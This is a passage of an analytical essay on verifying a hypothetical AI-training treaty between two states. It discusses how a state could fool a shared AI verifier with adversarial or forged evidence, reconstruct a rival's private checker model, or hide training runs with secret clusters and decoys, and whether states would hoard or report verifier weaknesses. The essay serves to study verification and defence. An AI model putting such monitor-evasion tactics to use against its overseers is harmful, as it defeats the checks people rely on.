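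None of this protects the treaty against forged documents, because the guarantee covers only inputs close to the one A submitted. If A invents a month of logs, the true logs will be far from the false ones, so the certificate won't cover them. A forgery that convincingly describes an idle data centre might even receive a strong certificate, with the verifier answering "consistent" in 99% of noisy runs and a radius of 1.16. A state that understood this would stop making small alterations and forge whole records wherever it could.

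### A second model that A has never seen

Each checking state could also train a private model and keep it secret from the state it is judging. State A can search the shared verifier for weaknesses as long as it likes, but it can't test anything on State B's private model.

As an invented example, suppose A's evidence fools the shared model 90% of the time, and evidence that fools the shared model also fools the private one 30% of the time. A would then fool both models in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of attempts. Without the private model, A would succeed in 90%.

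The 0.3 must be the private model's failure rate on evidence that has already fooled the shared model. B can't estimate it by testing the private model on ordinary cases, where it might fail only 5% of the time. Two models may fail on the same evidence because they were built from the same public model, or trained on the same web pages or the same invented examples of cheating. Even models with different designs can share weaknesses, as the image classifiers and Go programs did.

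Shared errors matter even more when A cheats repeatedly. If the months were independent, A would get through six of them with probability 0.27⁶, or about 0.04%. But suppose one trick in five fools the private model every time and the rest fool it one time in eight, which still averages 0.3. If A uses the same trick throughout, its chance of getting through all six months is about 11%, almost all of it from the tricks that fool the private model every time.

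B should therefore make its private model as different as it can. It could start from another base model, write its own examples of cheating, and add simple statistical checks that don't use a language model.

B's private model can't decide the case, because A has no way to check that B hasn't rigged it. B could instead be allowed to use the model's findings only to request more evidence or an inspection, with a fixed number of requests a year. This also limits the damage from mistakes. If the private model wrongly flags 5% of honest months, there is a 46% chance that it will flag at least one month in an honest year.

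A would try to reconstruct B's private model. It could train a range of models that B might have built and look for evidence that fools most of them. It would also learn a little from whether B asked for more evidence in each case. B can make this less informative by sometimes asking at random. But if A stole the private model, B would go on trusting it. Joint custody carries the same danger, which identical copies were supposed to remove.

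The method is also harder to use on secret evidence. B can run a private model on shared evidence at home, but to run it on A's secret logs, B would have to bring the model into a closed room in A's building, where A could try to steal it.

### Evidence that A can't edit

A second model helps little if both models read the same false records, so the states also need evidence from sources that A doesn't control. Cold War treaties relied heavily on such evidence. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) point out that the United States and the Soviet Union observed the SALT II limits on nuclear weapons until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified the treaty. There were no on-site inspections, so the two states depended on satellite images and other intelligence. Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in February 2023, but in January 2025 the US government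 still concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far beyond the treaty's limits.

Satellites are good at detecting missile silos because silos are hard to hide. Digging one American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, non-governmental analysts took two months to find hundreds of new silos in northern China. Radar satellites can also take images at night and through cloud.

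A large data centre is similarly hard to hide, but its purpose is less obvious. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a treaty between the United States and China much like the one between A and B, under which each must declare training runs above a certain size. A cluster that trains models may also serve customers, analyse intelligence or run permitted research. A satellite image of cooling equipment working at full capacity contradicts logs that record A's chips as idle. But if the logs record the chips as answering customers' questions, the image may be as consistent with that use as with a forbidden training run.

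The states could make satellites more useful by cooperating. Morić and Korda suggest that one state open selected silo doors while the other's satellite passes overhead. A and B might do something similar at data centres. B could name an hour at short notice, A would shut down the declared work, and B would check whether the site cooled and the readings on the sealed meters fell. Each state would also have to promise not to hide anything from the other's satellites. If B uses commercial satellites, it can publish the images as evidence without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

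A would respond by hiding the violation. Daley describes several ways to do this, including using a secret cluster and splitting a training run among firms or countries. A could also find a more efficient training method, so that a run below the cap produces a model the cap was meant to prevent. A could also use decoys. Morić and Korda accept that a satellite could count the warheads on display but couldn't tell a real one from a dummy.

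More monitoring also means more spying. Daley warns that even a series of narrow compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images, hiring records and publications. A naturally responds by disclosing less, which leaves B less certain and more likely to demand further access. Satellite images avoid part of this cycle because they are one of the few kinds of evidence B can collect without asking, but B can draw the same sort of extra conclusions from them.

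### Whether a state would report a weakness

Every defence so far assumes that A keeps any weakness it finds secret. If A reported it, the two states could retrain the verifier or at least watch for attempts to exploit it. Whether A would report it depends on what A might gain by waiting and on the risk that B finds the same weakness, since an input that helps A hide a training run could also help B hide one.

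A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Let G be A's gain from using the weakness some day, L the harm A would suffer if B used it, and r the chance that B finds it before then. If we assume that B would exploit whatever it found and that A would then get no benefit, hoarding pays when

(1 − r)G > rL.

A does better by reporting only if L is more than three times G when r = 25%, or larger than G when r = 50%. A state that never intends to cheat has a G of zero and should always report, so reports are likely to come from the states B least needs to worry about.

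Governments have faced much the same choice with flaws in ordinary software. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can tell the software's maker, who will fix it, or keep it secret for spying and hope that no rival finds it. The United States has an inter-agency process for deciding which to do, and its critics have long argued about how often two parties find the same flaw.

### How often rivals find the same flaw

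The best-known estimate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research institute RAND. It covers more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, under 1% over 90 days, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

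At 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody finds a given flaw within five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. That is probably too low. Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long exploits last, using 127 cases that were either still secret or publicly exposed and whose starting dates they knew. Half became public within 5.07 years, which puts the five-year chance at about 50%. The yearly figure is a median across years and covers a broader set of exploits, including some whose status was unknown, which may explain much of the gap.

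| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly rate | Secret flaws that outsiders disclosed in a typical year | 5.7%, or about 25% over five years |
| Ablon and Bogart, survival analysis | Time until a secret flaw became public | About 50% within five years |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock* | Serious reported flaws that somebody else also reported | 12.7% overall |

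Herr and colleagues studied more than 2,600 flaws in four widely used programs. The share reported a second time ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL, a cryptography library, to 21.9% for Android. They revised their first version because some apparent duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice.

These rates shouldn't be compounded over five years, because they aren't yearly rates. For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of the second reports arrived within a month. Makers usually fix a flaw soon after the first report, which leaves people little reason to report it again, so the true rate of rediscovery may be higher than 12.7%. Herr and colleagues cite earlier estimates that were lower, including one of just under 8% for Microsoft software.

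Neither study measures quite what A needs to know. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected, in a 2017 article by The Intercept, that RAND had counted flaws that became public, while critics of hoarding worry about flaws that a rival finds and keeps secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made the same point and added that the data came from a small and possibly unusual collection. The objection is stronger for a treaty because the public would never have the verifier, so two governments with strong reasons to keep their findings secret would do almost all the searching.

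The chance that B has also found A's favourite weakness depends on how many the verifier has. If B finds 50 out of 1,000 that are equally easy to find, the chance is 5%. If there are only 100, it is 50%. KataGo's developer thought that each attack on that program had found one or two of many flaws, which suggests that the larger total is closer to the truth. Ablon and Bogart note that abundant flaws weaken the case for reporting in another way, because fixing one gives little protection when an attacker can find the next. A would gain little safety by reporting its discovery if B already had 49 others.

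### Searching with AI

AI has made this search much faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Publicly disclosed software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing claims to have found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

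Two searchers may find different flaws even if both search faster. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, says its NOVA system found 14,090 flaws in open-source software in two months, and that only 85 matched public records. Most of those 85 became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. The company hadn't named any of the affected projects when Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) appeared, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

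*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a smaller test in which the firm Echo gave three leading AI models the same code. Together they found 121 distinct potential flaws, but 100 of these appeared in only one model's results and just one appeared in all three. Even so, if you pick one model's finding at random, there is about a 16% chance that a particular second model also found it. That overlap came from one round of scanning, whereas RAND's 5.7% built up over a year. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a rival who keeps scanning with several models could find a good share of A's hoard.

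If AI doubled RAND's yearly rate to 11.4%, the five-year chance would rise from 25% to 45%. A would then do better to report the weakness if L were more than about 1.2 times G. Nobody has measured such a rate for AI models under attack, let alone for a treaty verifier, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the decision is to the rate.

B may also need only a hint to find a weakness that A has discovered. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. If a satellite image made B suspicious of one verdict, B could tell its agents to look for weaknesses in how the verifier reads that kind of evidence. A weakness is harder for A to keep secret once A has used it, because the submission that exploited it stays on file and B can start its search there.

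A state that has already used a weakness to cheat has the strongest reason not to report it, because its rival would immediately search that state's past submissions for the same trick.

### Making it worthwhile to report

The treaty could reward states for reporting weaknesses, perhaps with an extra inspection. But if there are many weaknesses, State A could collect rewards for reporting fifty minor ones and keep the most useful one secret. Neither state can prove that it has reported every weakness it knows about.

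Frequent replacement of the verifier is harder to get around. If each yearly replacement removed half of the weaknesses A had found, only about 3% would survive five replacements, and A would have less reason to save one for later. But a replacement may still leave related weaknesses. Retraining the Go program KataGo against the ring attack left a variant that attackers could find with a little more work.

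A state that does want to report a weakness may need to wait until a repaired version is ready, since its rival could use the weakness in the meantime. To prove the date of its discovery, it can publish a hash of its report that day and reveal the report later. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* explains that Anthropic already does this for software flaws that its Mythos model has found. A and B should publish only the hash, because a description of the subject might help the other state's agents.

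Even an honest state may hesitate to report a weakness, because the treaty's opponents at home can use the report to argue against the treaty. Daley recalls a similar argument over a nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and what other traces the explosion left. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that were ideal for cheating and argued that any remaining risk was reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters replied that muffling a test was difficult and that a state caught cheating would face consequences.

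Daley suggests that both sides agree on assumptions before testing for weaknesses, and that independent teams repeat the tests. A panel that both states trust could handle the sensitive parts and publish its conclusions and margins of error, but not the method. A could then report a weakness to the panel without showing B's sceptics, or its own, how to exploit it. But the panel would need to see each state's most damaging discoveries, and a state that doesn't trust the panel with them will keep them secret.
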